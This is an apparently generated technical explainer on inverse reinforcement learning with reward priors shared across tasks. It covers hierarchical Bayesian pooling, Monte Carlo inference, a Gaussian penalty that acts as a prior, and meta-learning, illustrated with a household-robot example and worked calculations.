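# Reward priors shared across many tasks: hierarchical Bayesian and meta-learned inverse reinforcement learning

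## Why reward inference needs a prior, and how tasks can share one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. It represents those wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The evidence is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the situations a person met and the actions they took. A handful of demonstrations usually fits many reward functions, so an IRL method also needs a prior, a starting view of which reward functions are plausible. A designer can write the prior by hand, or the method can learn it from related tasks, such as the same job done for other people, and use it wherever demonstrations are scarce.

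Suppose the owner of a household robot steers it by remote control a few times as it carries laundry from the bathroom to the bedroom. The robot has to infer from these runs how much the owner cares about speed, the vase in the hall and keeping away from people.

### The decision problem and its reward

Researchers usually describe such a job as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the robot, a state records where it is, where the people are and what it is carrying. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

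A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The optimal Q-value of an action, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected sum from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL, as Arora and Doshi (2018) define it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from demonstrations and an MDP without its reward, and looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. As a reason to learn the reward instead of just copying the owner's actions, Arora and Doshi repeat an argument from Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 1998. He argued that even slight changes to the environment can make a copied policy useless,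 while the reward function still applies. If someone moves the sofa, a copied route runs into it, but the learner can still use the reward "be quick, but stay away from people" to find another route.

Many methods represent the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$. One feature might be the time a step takes and another the robot's distance from the nearest person. Inferring the reward then means inferring the weights.

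A task, here, is one decision problem with its own reward function. Two owners who want different things in identical flats present two tasks.

### From reward to behaviour

To reason backwards from actions to rewards, the robot needs a behaviour model: an assumption about how a person with a given reward function acts. The usual one makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{\exp\big(c\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(c\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

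Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the standard Boltzmann rationality model. The constant $c$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who brought Bayesian inference to the problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. At $c=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $c$ grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

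Suppose the robot can go straight past someone on the sofa or take a detour, and the detour's Q-value for this owner is higher by 1. The model gives the detour a probability of 0.73 with $c=1$ and 0.95 with $c=3$. The probability depends only on $c$ times the difference between the two Q-values. Doubling every reward and halving $c$ therefore predicts the same behaviour, so no demonstration can distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) deals with this by fixing the overall size of the reward function and putting a separate prior on $c$. The paper also calls parametric forms like this one "rather awkward and hard to justify", which is fair, since people's choices need not follow an exponential curve. This form remains the common choice because it allows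 for mistakes and is easy to compute with.

### What a few demonstrations leave open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already treated degeneracy as a key issue: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. A constant reward is the extreme case, because if every action in every state earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show that the set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations can only shrink as demonstrations are added, but can still contain a constant reward after all of them.

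Under the exponential behaviour model, by contrast, a constant reward makes both routes equally likely, so an owner who keeps choosing the detour provides evidence against a constant reward. Three detours in three runs have probability 1/8 under a constant reward and 0.39 under the reward from the example above with $c=1$. This ratio of about three to one is only weak evidence.

The exponential model cannot detect a constant added to a reward function. In a task that never ends, adding $k$ to every reward raises every Q-value by $k/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The model also cannot detect the addition of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along any route, these additions telescope to a sum that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of routes from that point does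 not change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that such ambiguity persists even with unlimited data. It is harmless as long as the robot acts in the environment where it learned, because all these rewards have the same optimal actions there.

States that nobody visited are a more practical problem. If none of the owner's runs went near the nursery, many different rewards for entering it fit the runs equally well. The runs do rule out a very high reward, because a competent owner would then have gone there. Skalse and colleagues make this precise for an optimal demonstrator, showing that the reward in reachable but unvisited states can vary greatly but not arbitrarily. A demonstrator who follows the exponential model would eventually visit every reachable state, but three runs are too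 few to rely on that.

The robot also cannot learn a feature's weight if the feature never varied across the states the robot could have reached. Suppose the owner made all the recordings alone in the flat, so the feature $\phi$ for closeness to other people was zero in every reachable state. The term $w\phi$ is then zero for any weight $w$, and the recordings are equally probable whether the owner dreads the robot brushing past guests or would not mind at all. More runs without guests would not change this. When guests arrive, the robot's behaviour around them depends entirely on what it assumed before it saw any data.

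Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two problems. Reward inference is underspecified even in the limit of many demonstrations, and the demonstrations are also few. More data of the same kind solves only the second problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows, for a closely related behaviour model, that demonstrations of one reward in sufficiently different environments determine it up to a constant. But this requires the same owner, with the same wants, to act in several different settings. Other owners have other rewards, so to use their recordings the robot needs some account of how one person's wants relate to another's.

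### Bayes' rule for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir draw a small MDP in which three quite different reward functions each explain the same behaviour, and conclude that the answer should be a probability distribution over rewards. Bayes' rule supplies it. For demonstrations $D$, a list of state–action pairs,

$$P(R\mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a\mid s,R)$$

The posterior is the prior $P(R)$ times the probability that the behaviour model gives to the demonstrations under $R$, rescaled to sum to one.

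For example, suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, the owner wants distance from people and the detour's Q-value is higher by 1. Under the second, the owner wants speed and it is lower by 1. With $c=1$, each detour multiplies the odds for "distance" by $0.73/0.27$, or about 2.7. If the robot starts at even odds, one detour raises the probability of "distance" to 73% and three raise it to 95%. If it starts at 10%, the probability reaches only 23% after one detour and 69% after three, so with this little data the prior can determine which route the robot takes.

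IRL algorithms that don't use Bayes' rule still rely on a prior, because a rule for breaking ties between rewards acts as one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete and optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) reports a broader result by Choi and Kim, that most of the non-Bayesian IRL algorithms in the literature amount to the same search for the most probable reward, with different priors and measures of fit.

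Handwritten priors are usually generic. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states should have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior when a few goal states should have much higher rewards than the rest. For adventure games they used a prior that ties together the rewards of neighbouring states. A robot couldn't learn from any of these how much people tend to mind a machine passing close by, but it might learn that from data collected in other homes.

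Judging whether one prior works better than another takes a measure of error. Comparing the inferred reward with the true one number by number is misleading, since two rewards can differ everywhere and recommend the same actions. The usual measure is the expected value difference, which Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) define in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Find the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward $\hat R$, and ask how much *true* reward it gives up:

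$$\text{EVD} = V_R(\pi_R) - V_R(\pi_{\hat R})$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the optimal policy for $R$, and $V_R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward $R$. Lower values are better, and zero is perfect. Levine and colleagues computed this measure both where the demonstrations took place and in four newly generated environments, because a reward built on the wrong features can do well there but badly elsewhere. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, so it is used mostly in simulations.

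### Three treatments of several tasks

Now suppose there are $M$ homes, with demonstrations $D_1,\dots,D_M$ and unknown rewards $R_1,\dots,R_M$. The documentation for Stan, a Bayesian modelling program, compares the options and gives the names statisticians use for them.

*No pooling* treats the homes as unrelated. The robot applies Bayes' rule to each $D_m$ separately, starting from the same handwritten prior each time, so what it learned in the first forty homes doesn't help in the forty-first.

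*Complete pooling* assumes one common reward and multiplies the likelihoods from all the homes. This makes the most of scarce data if all the owners want the same thing, but if they don't, the robot becomes confident in an average reward that may not match any owner's.

*Partial pooling* lets each home have its own reward but supposes that all of them come from one distribution with unknown parameters $\psi$. This distribution is the shared prior. The parameters need an initial belief of their own, the hyperprior $P(\psi)$, and the robot infers everything together:

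$$P(\psi,R_1,\dots,R_M\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)\;\propto\;P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(R_m\mid\psi)\,P(D_m\mid R_m)$$

Demonstrations in one home shift the belief about that home's reward, which shifts the belief about $\psi$, which shifts the belief about every other home's reward. If $\psi$ were known, the product would split into $M$ separate problems, and demonstrations in one home would not affect beliefs about the others.

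Using a single distribution for every home is justified if the homes are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any data, one could shuffle their labels without changing one's beliefs about their rewards. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) reviews the theorems that connect this assumption to modelling. Roughly, if the series of homes could go on indefinitely, exchangeable rewards can be modelled as independent draws from one unknown distribution, and a coherent analysis then needs a prior over that distribution.

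Homes can differ widely and still be exchangeable, as long as we have no advance information about which homes differ and in which direction. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1972 to assuming exchangeability for schools, because records show that schools differ widely. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that he mistook "exchangeable" for "identical". If the robot's designer knows that home 3 has a toddler, however, the labels do carry information and the plain model is wrong. The designer can fix this by adding the toddler to the model as a variable that predicts the weight, or by treating homes with and without toddlers as two groups, each exchangeable within itself. Exchangeability also requires a new home to belong to the same series as the old ones, so it does not justify applying a prior learned in family flats to a nursing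 home.

### Five homes and one weight

Partial pooling comes down to simple arithmetic in the case of a single number. Five homes each have a true weight $\theta_m$ on keeping away from people. One demonstration in each home yields an estimate $y_m$ that is right on average but noisy, with variance $\sigma^2=1$. The true weights vary between homes with variance $\tau^2=0.25$ around a group mean $\mu$. Both distributions are normal, and every demonstration is sound. (Real IRL does not produce estimates with tidy normal noise, so this is a simplification, but the way the weighting works carries over.)

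Suppose the estimates are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 1, so take $\mu=1$. For the home with the estimate of 3, the robot has two pieces of information: its own estimate, with variance 1, and the knowledge that homes lie around 1, with variance 0.25. Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is one over the variance. That gives a precision of 1 for the estimate and 4 for the group. The share that goes to the group mean is the shrinkage factor:

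$$B=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}=\frac{1}{1+0.25}=0.8,\qquad \hat\theta_m = B\mu+(1-B)\,y_m$$

The revised estimate is $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$. The correction is large because the two variances imply that homes rarely differ from one another by as much as 2, while single demonstrations often miss by 1 or more. Most of the gap between 3 and 1 is therefore probably noise. The other four estimates become 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8.

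With $n$ demonstrations in a home, the noise variance of its estimate falls to $1/n$ and the factor becomes $B=1/(1+0.25n)$. The table shows results for the home whose own estimate is 3, assuming that this estimate and the group mean stay fixed as $n$ grows. It also gives the average squared error of the three treatments when all five homes have $n$ demonstrations, the variances are known, and the group mean is estimated from the five homes.

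| Demonstrations per home | Shrinkage factor | Revised estimate | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

With one demonstration per home, complete pooling, which assumes that all five homes share the same reward, is nearly as good as partial pooling and far better than separate inference. With sixteen per home, separate inference has almost caught up with partial pooling, while complete pooling has stopped improving because more data can't remove the real differences between homes. Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, but its margin over the better of the two simple methods is small at either end and largest in the middle. It also avoids having to guess beforehand which simple method will work better.

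The formula also covers the owner who recorded everything in an empty flat. Those runs contain no information about the weight on keeping away from people, which is the same as having $n=0$. The factor is then 1, and the robot's estimate is the group mean, which comes entirely from the shared prior.

### Where the prior's own numbers come from

In the example, $\tau^2$ was given. In practice the robot has to learn it from the same five homes, using either empirical Bayes or full hierarchical Bayes. Empirical Bayes estimates the shared prior from the data, for instance by maximum likelihood, and then treats that estimate as known. Full hierarchical Bayes, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use, starts from a hyperprior, computes a posterior over shared priors and averages over it.

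The five estimates above have a sample variance of 1.375. Noise accounts for 1 of this, which leaves 0.375 as a rough empirical Bayes estimate of $\tau^2$. The shrinkage factor is then 0.73, and the estimate of 3 moves to about 1.55. That is close to the right answer, partly by luck. Under the assumptions of the example, five estimates have a sample variance below 1 about 47% of the time. If that happens, the rough estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero, the shrinkage factor is 1, and the robot concludes that all five owners want exactly the same thing. A full Bayesian treatment would avoid that conclusion by keeping some probability on larger values of $\tau^2$.

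Empirical Bayes is also overconfident about the group mean. If the robot treats $\mu=1$ as a fact, the variance it reports for a home with one demonstration is 0.2. If it accounts for having estimated $\mu$ from only five noisy numbers, the variance is 0.36. For a sixth home with no demonstrations, the figures are 0.25 and 0.5. These gaps shrink as the number of homes grows, and with hundreds of tasks empirical Bayes is often good enough. With five, full Bayes is safer, but it takes more computation and somebody still has to choose a hyperprior.

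### Meta-learning

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, has the same aim but doesn't require an explicit prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish multi-task learning, which aims to do better on the tasks at hand, from transfer learning, which aims to find a suitable bias for future tasks. Meta-learning belongs with transfer learning. Training runs in two loops. An inner loop adapts a model to one task using a few of its demonstrations, and an outer loop adjusts the inner loop's starting point so that the adapted model does well on demonstrations held back from that task. After many source tasks, the starting point reflects what they have in common, and a new task needs only the inner loop. A learned starting point can act much like a prior. If the weight starts at 1 and the new home's estimate is 3, one gradient step of size 0.2 on the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ gives $1+0.2\times2=1.4$,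 the same as the Bayesian answer for one demonstration. With sixteen demonstrations, the Bayesian estimate moves to 2.6, but the gradient step still gives 1.4 if the loss is an average over demonstrations. How far a meta-learned model moves from its starting point depends on the size and number of its steps, so additional demonstrations move it further only if the designers arrange for those to grow with the evidence.

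## A hierarchical Bayesian model of many reward functions

Partial pooling was applied to preferences before it was used in IRL. In *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009) applied it to hearing aids, which must be tuned to each patient's taste through many tedious listening tests. They used data from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, each of whom had compared 576 pairs of sound samples. The model gives each listener a utility function that scores every sound, and sounds with higher scores are exponentially more likely to win a comparison. Within each group, the utility functions come from one Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and covariance.

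Birlutiu and colleagues fitted this shared prior by estimating each listener's utilities under the current prior, re-estimating the prior's mean and covariance from those utilities, and repeating both steps until the estimates converged. To test the result, they left out one listener at a time, learned the prior from the others, and compared it with a flat prior. Where the two priors led to different predictions, the learned prior did better, especially when the left-out listener had made only a few comparisons.

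Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf extended the hierarchical model to Markov decision processes in 2011 and describe their work as a generalisation of Birlutiu's. Choosing between two sounds has no effect on which sounds come next, but an action in a Markov decision process affects which states come next, so the probability of choosing it depends on the rewards of all the states that can follow.

### The model, level by level

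The model has four levels, and each one generates the next:

$$(\psi,\xi)\sim\eta,\qquad R_m\sim\psi,\qquad \pi_m\sim\xi(\cdot\mid R_m),\qquad D_m\sim\pi_m$$

The designer chooses the top-level hyperprior $\eta$, which generates a reward prior $\psi$ and a policy prior $\xi$ that all $M$ tasks share. For each task, the reward prior generates a reward function $R_m$, the policy prior generates a policy $\pi_m$ for someone with that reward, and the policy generates the demonstration $D_m$. For the household robot, $\psi$ describes what owners tend to want and $\xi$ describes how carefully they tend to steer. The robot sees only the demonstrations and has to infer the two priors, the reward functions and the policies.

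In their first version of the model, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use the exponential behaviour model with a separate constant $c_m$ for each task. The policy prior is then a Gamma distribution over $c$ whose two parameters are unknown, so the robot can also learn from other homes how reliable people's steering usually is.

The reward prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which generates a non-negative reward for each state, with the rewards summing to one. A state to avoid is therefore one with less reward than its neighbours, not one with negative reward. The distribution has one parameter per state. The relative sizes of the parameters set the average reward of each state, and their total sets how much rewards differ between tasks. If the total is large, all owners have nearly the same rewards.

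This prior attaches rewards to individual states, so it only helps with tasks that have the same states. What the robot learned about the hall in one flat would not help in a flat with a different layout, unless the designer rewrote the reward in terms of features that both flats have.

### Why the tasks are linked

The robot does not know $\psi$ and $\xi$, so it has to average over the possibilities:

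$$P(R_1,\dots,R_M\mid D)=\int \Big[\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(R_m\mid\psi,\xi,D_m)\Big]\,dP(\psi,\xi\mid D)$$

Inside the brackets the shared prior is fixed, so the tasks are independent. Averaging over possible priors links the tasks, because the result generally does not factor into one term per task.

Suppose the designer considers two reward priors equally likely. Under the first, 90% of owners want the robot to keep its distance from people, and under the second only 10% do. Before any demonstrations, the chance that the owner of home 2 wants distance is 50%. Long recordings in home 1 then leave no doubt that its owner wants distance. This raises the probability of the first prior to 90%, and the chance for home 2 becomes $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$, or 82%. If the designer had known from the start that the first prior was correct, the recordings in home 1 would not have changed the chance for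 home 2, which would have stayed at 90%.

### Sampling with joint weights

Nobody can compute this average exactly except in tiny problems. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf approximate it with a Monte Carlo algorithm, which guesses many times and gives more weight to the better guesses:

1. Draw a reward prior and a policy prior from the hyperprior.
2. For every task $m$, draw a reward $R_m^{(k)}$ and a constant $c_m^{(k)}$ from them.
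3. Solve each task's decision problem for its sampled reward, and compute the probability $p_m^{(k)}$ that the resulting policy would produce the demonstrated actions.
4. Repeat this $K$ times, and give the $k$-th draw the weight

$$q^{(k)}=\frac{\prod_m p_m^{(k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\prod_m p_m^{(j)}}$$

The estimate of each task's reward is the weighted average of its sampled rewards, $\hat R_m=\sum_k q^{(k)}R_m^{(k)}$.

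The algorithm converges to the right answer with enough draws, but it can need a very large number of them. Each draw contains a guess for every task, and all those guesses share a single weight, which is a product over tasks. A draw that fits nineteen homes well and the twentieth very badly therefore gets almost no weight, so the algorithm effectively discards the nineteen good guesses.

Importance sampling draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to match another. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that, in a fairly general setting, this takes about $e^{L}$ draws, where $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Here, $L$ measures how much the demonstrations change the robot's beliefs. If the demonstrations in each home contribute 2 units to $L$, one home needs about $e^2\approx7$ draws, while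 twenty homes need $e^{40}$, or roughly $2\times10^{17}$. With twenty homes, each draw involves solving twenty decision problems. Longer demonstrations are more informative, so they increase $L$ and the number of draws needed.

Because the tasks are independent given the shared prior, a different scheme could take less computation. For every draw of the prior, one could try many rewards in each home, average the probabilities $p_m$ within each home, and then multiply the averages. This way, the number of draws would not have to grow exponentially with the number of homes just to find good rewards for all of them at once.

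Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead suggest Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which moves from one guess to the next and tends to stay near guesses that make the demonstrations probable. They had already used it in a single-task model in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011), where 10,000 steps were enough, with the first 2,000 discarded.

### A prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is

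The second version of the model replaces the exponential curve with a belief about how good the demonstrator is, which the paper argues is more natural to state. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal for a reward if its value from every state is less than $\varepsilon$ below that of an optimal policy. The designer chooses a prior over $\varepsilon$, such as an exponential distribution, which makes large losses unlikely.

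Inference then runs in a different order. The robot first infers a distribution over policies from the demonstrations, without reference to rewards. In a small problem, this can be as simple as counting how often the owner took each action in each state. The robot then samples $K$ policies and computes each policy's loss under each candidate reward. For a given $\varepsilon$, it spreads probability evenly over the rewards for which the loss is below $\varepsilon$ (or unevenly, if the designer prefers some rewards). Finally, it averages over $\varepsilon$ and the sampled policies. A more recent Bayesian method, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also infers policies from demonstrations, then rewards from policies.

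For example, a single sampled policy might lose 0, 0.5 and 2 under three candidate rewards. If $\varepsilon$ has an exponential prior with mean 1, it falls below 0.5 with probability 0.39, in which case only the first reward qualifies. It falls between 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.47, which the first two rewards split equally. It exceeds 2 with probability 0.14, which all three rewards split equally. The rewards' probabilities are therefore about 0.67, 0.28 and 0.05.

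In this calculation, a constant reward qualifies for every $\varepsilon$ and every sampled policy because it makes every policy optimal, so no other reward can do better. Demonstrations cannot count against it as they can under the exponential behaviour model, so the designer has to exclude it or give it little weight in the prior.

The advantage of this version is a guarantee. For a finite set of rewards with values between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove that the expected error in the estimated value function, taken at the worst state, is at most

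$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\Big(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\Big)$$

With $\gamma=0.95$, values can be as high as 20, and the bound is about 6.1 for 100 sampled policies and 0.70 for 10,000. The bound shrinks at the usual rate for random sampling. It does not grow rapidly as tasks are added, whereas the computation needed for the joint weights does.

But the bound covers only the error from using $K$ samples in place of the exact posterior. It does not depend on the number of demonstrations, and the exact posterior can be far from the truth if there are few demonstrations or the prior over $\varepsilon$ is wrong. The theorem also does not directly apply to infinite sets of rewards, such as the set of rewards with continuous weights. For those, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw a finite number of rewards from a prior and run the same procedure, but they do not bound the error this introduces.

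The multi-task algorithm printed for this version has a more basic gap. It draws shared priors from the hyperprior but does not reweight them by how well they explain the other tasks. As written, the algorithm therefore does not use demonstrations in one home to update the estimate for another.

### What the experiments compared

The first experiments use the chain task, a standard toy problem in which an agent moves along a row of states. In the five-state version, one reward is 0.2, another is 1 and the rest are zero. With plenty of data from a single task, the optimality version was consistently better than an imitator, which copies the demonstrated behaviour without inferring a reward. The first version, with its joint weights, converged slowly, as the sample-size estimate predicts for long demonstrations, even with one task.

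For the multi-task comparison, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew rewards from a Dirichlet distribution and divided 10 demonstrations among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks. The first version's advantage over the imitator grew with the number of tasks. This is only weak evidence that sharing matters most when each task has little data, because the comparison does not separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of inferring rewards. A reward learner without sharing might also have a larger advantage when the imitator has only one demonstration to copy.

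The second, more informative set of experiments used randomly generated decision problems with four actions, each of which led to a random state in its own quarter or so of the state space. The tasks' rewards were drawn from a common Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters were drawn from Gamma distributions. Each task had one 50-step demonstration by a demonstrator following the exponential behaviour model, with $c$ between 2 and 8. The measure was the value lost relative to the optimal policy, summed over all states and averaged over 100 runs.

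With 20 tasks, the earlier single-task model led to better policies than the demonstrator's own. This is possible because the demonstrator makes random mistakes that an optimal policy for a roughly correct reward avoids. The hierarchical model, this time with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, did clearly better still. When Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf held $c$ at 8 and increased the number of tasks, the hierarchical model improved, while the single-task model slowly got worse. They attribute the decline to its assumption that all demonstrations share one reward, since each new task adds another reward that the single estimate has to fit.

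In the terms of the five-homes example, the hierarchical model beat complete pooling. The comparison left out the other simple alternative, running the same sampler separately on each task, which is harder to beat when tasks differ a lot. The conditions also favoured the model, because the tasks came from the same kind of hierarchy it assumes and the demonstrators followed its behaviour model. The results therefore show only that the inference works when its assumptions hold.

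### A penalty in place of sampling

All of these problems are small. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) calls inference in the 2011 model intractable even for moderately sized finite decision problems. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) still describes Bayesian IRL as hard to scale and confined to relatively simple environments. Samplers have since become faster. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) reports a 4.79-fold speedup from eight parallel workers for a model that groups demonstrators, but its test environment is a 10-by-10 grid.

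Gleave and Habryka avoid sampling altogether. They start from maximum causal entropy IRL, which looks for one best set of reward weights $\theta$ instead of a distribution. Its behaviour model resembles the exponential one, except that the demonstrator also earns a bonus for acting randomly, now and at every later step. The method is cheap because the slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form:

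$$\nabla_\theta \log P(D\mid\theta)= F(D)-F(\pi_\theta)$$

for a single demonstration, where $F(D)$ is the discounted total of each feature along it and $F(\pi_\theta)$ is the total that the model expects under the current weights. If the owner spends more time far from people than the model expects, the weight on distance goes up. This continues until the totals match.

To share information between tasks, Gleave and Habryka subtract a penalty for straying from the average task. Task $i$ then maximises

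$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(D_i^{(j)}\mid\theta_i)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

where $j$ runs over the task's $n$ demonstrations and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of all the tasks' current weights.

This is a Gaussian shared prior in another form. Suppose each task's weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\theta_i-\mu\rVert^2/2\tau^2)$. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum:

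$$\log P(\theta_i\mid D_i,\mu)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(D_i^{(j)}\mid\theta_i)-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert\theta_i-\mu\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

With $\mu=\bar\theta$ and $\lambda=1/\tau^2$, this is the same objective, so the weights that maximise it are the most probable ones under the Gaussian prior. In the five-homes example $\tau^2$ was 0.25, so $\lambda=4$. Maximising $-\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2-\tfrac42(\theta-1)^2$ gives $\theta=1.4$, as before.

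$\lambda$ therefore sets the degree of pooling. When $\lambda$ is zero, the tasks are unrelated, and as it grows, their weights converge to a single set, which is complete pooling. Complete pooling requires learning the mean from the tasks. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), the designer fixes the prior mean in advance, so letting the prior variance go to zero makes the learner ignore the demonstrations entirely.

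Unlike the full hierarchical model, the penalty returns a single estimate for each task, with no measure of uncertainty, and treats the current mean as known. It also applies the same $\lambda$ to every weight, so it cannot reflect that listeners agree on one aspect of sound and differ on another, as the covariance that Birlutiu and colleagues estimated could.

The method also cannot learn $\lambda$ by optimising it together with the rewards. The peak of a Gaussian density rises without limit as its variance shrinks, so the optimiser could always improve its score by making the rewards identical across tasks and sending $\tau^2$ to zero. The user has to set $\lambda$ by hand or test several values on held-out data.

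The loss printed in the 2018 paper sums the log-probabilities of a task's demonstrations, but the printed gradient averages them. The prior gradually loses influence as demonstrations are added when the log-probabilities are summed. If they are averaged, as in the earlier gradient-step example, sixteen demonstrations have no more total weight than one, which amounts to narrowing the prior as data comes in. An implementation should therefore use the sum, or else divide $\lambda$ by the number of demonstrations.

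### One demonstration in a gridworld

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty in a 9-by-9 grid whose cells contained dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. The three reward functions assign the same values to dirt, grass and lava, including a reward of −10 for lava. Of the two metals, A rewards only silver, B rewards only gold, and A+B rewards both. Two of the tasks had 1,000 demonstrations each, while the third, the target, had between 0 and 100. The learner had no information about what each cell contained and had to estimate a separate reward for every cell.

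With the penalty, the learner found a near-optimal policy for the target after two demonstrations in all five runs, and in the best run it needed only one. Without sharing, even the best run needed 50 or more, and after 100 demonstrations several runs still earned negative totals. Complete pooling did well on A+B but never earned a positive total on A or B.

The true weights go a long way towards explaining this pattern. With no demonstrations of the target, the penalty pulls its weights to the mean of the other two tasks:

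| Target | True weights for gold and silver | Mean of the other two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| B | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 |
| A+B | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For A and B, the shared mean gives the wrong metal the higher weight, and every method failed on these two when it had no demonstrations of the target. For A+B, the mean has the right proportions. In all three cases, the other tasks supply everything else about the grid, above all where the lava is, so a single demonstration only has to correct the preference between gold and silver. This is a very favourable case for sharing, because the tasks have the same map and differ in only two of their five weights.

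The result also depends on $\lambda$ when demonstrations are scarce. Of the three values Gleave and Habryka tried, 0.1 gave the highest average and the most consistent results, and they used it for the main comparison. Results varied widely between runs at 0.01, as expected of a weak prior, and also at 1. They suspect that a prior as strong as 1 makes the target too sensitive to the particular demonstrations recorded for the other tasks. After about 20 demonstrations, all three values led to near-optimal policies.

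### From gridworlds to simulated control

Maximum causal entropy IRL in this form needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states, and a robot arm has neither. For such problems, Gleave and Habryka used adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One represents the reward and learns to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour. The other is a policy that learns to earn that reward, which makes its behaviour harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

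Penalising distances between network weights makes little sense, because the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how much the reward changes. They therefore used Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm, to learn a common starting point $\phi$ for the reward network. Reptile picks a task, trains the network on it for $N$ steps from $\phi$ to reach weights $\theta_N$, and then moves the starting point part of the way towards $\theta_N$ with the update $\phi\leftarrow\phi+\alpha(\theta_N-\phi)$. They tried this both with a new random policy for every task and with a separate policy kept for each task.

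The test was a version of mountain car, a simulated control problem in which an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb out of a valley. This version had a flag on each of two hills, one worth 100 points and the other worth −100. When the good flag was always on the same side, ordinary adversarial IRL found a near-optimal policy from a single demonstration, so sharing across tasks was unnecessary. It could not reliably solve the task even with 100 demonstrations when the good flag changed sides at random between episodes and could be identified only by its colour. The shared starting point failed too, because Reptile can only learn from an inner loop that makes progress.

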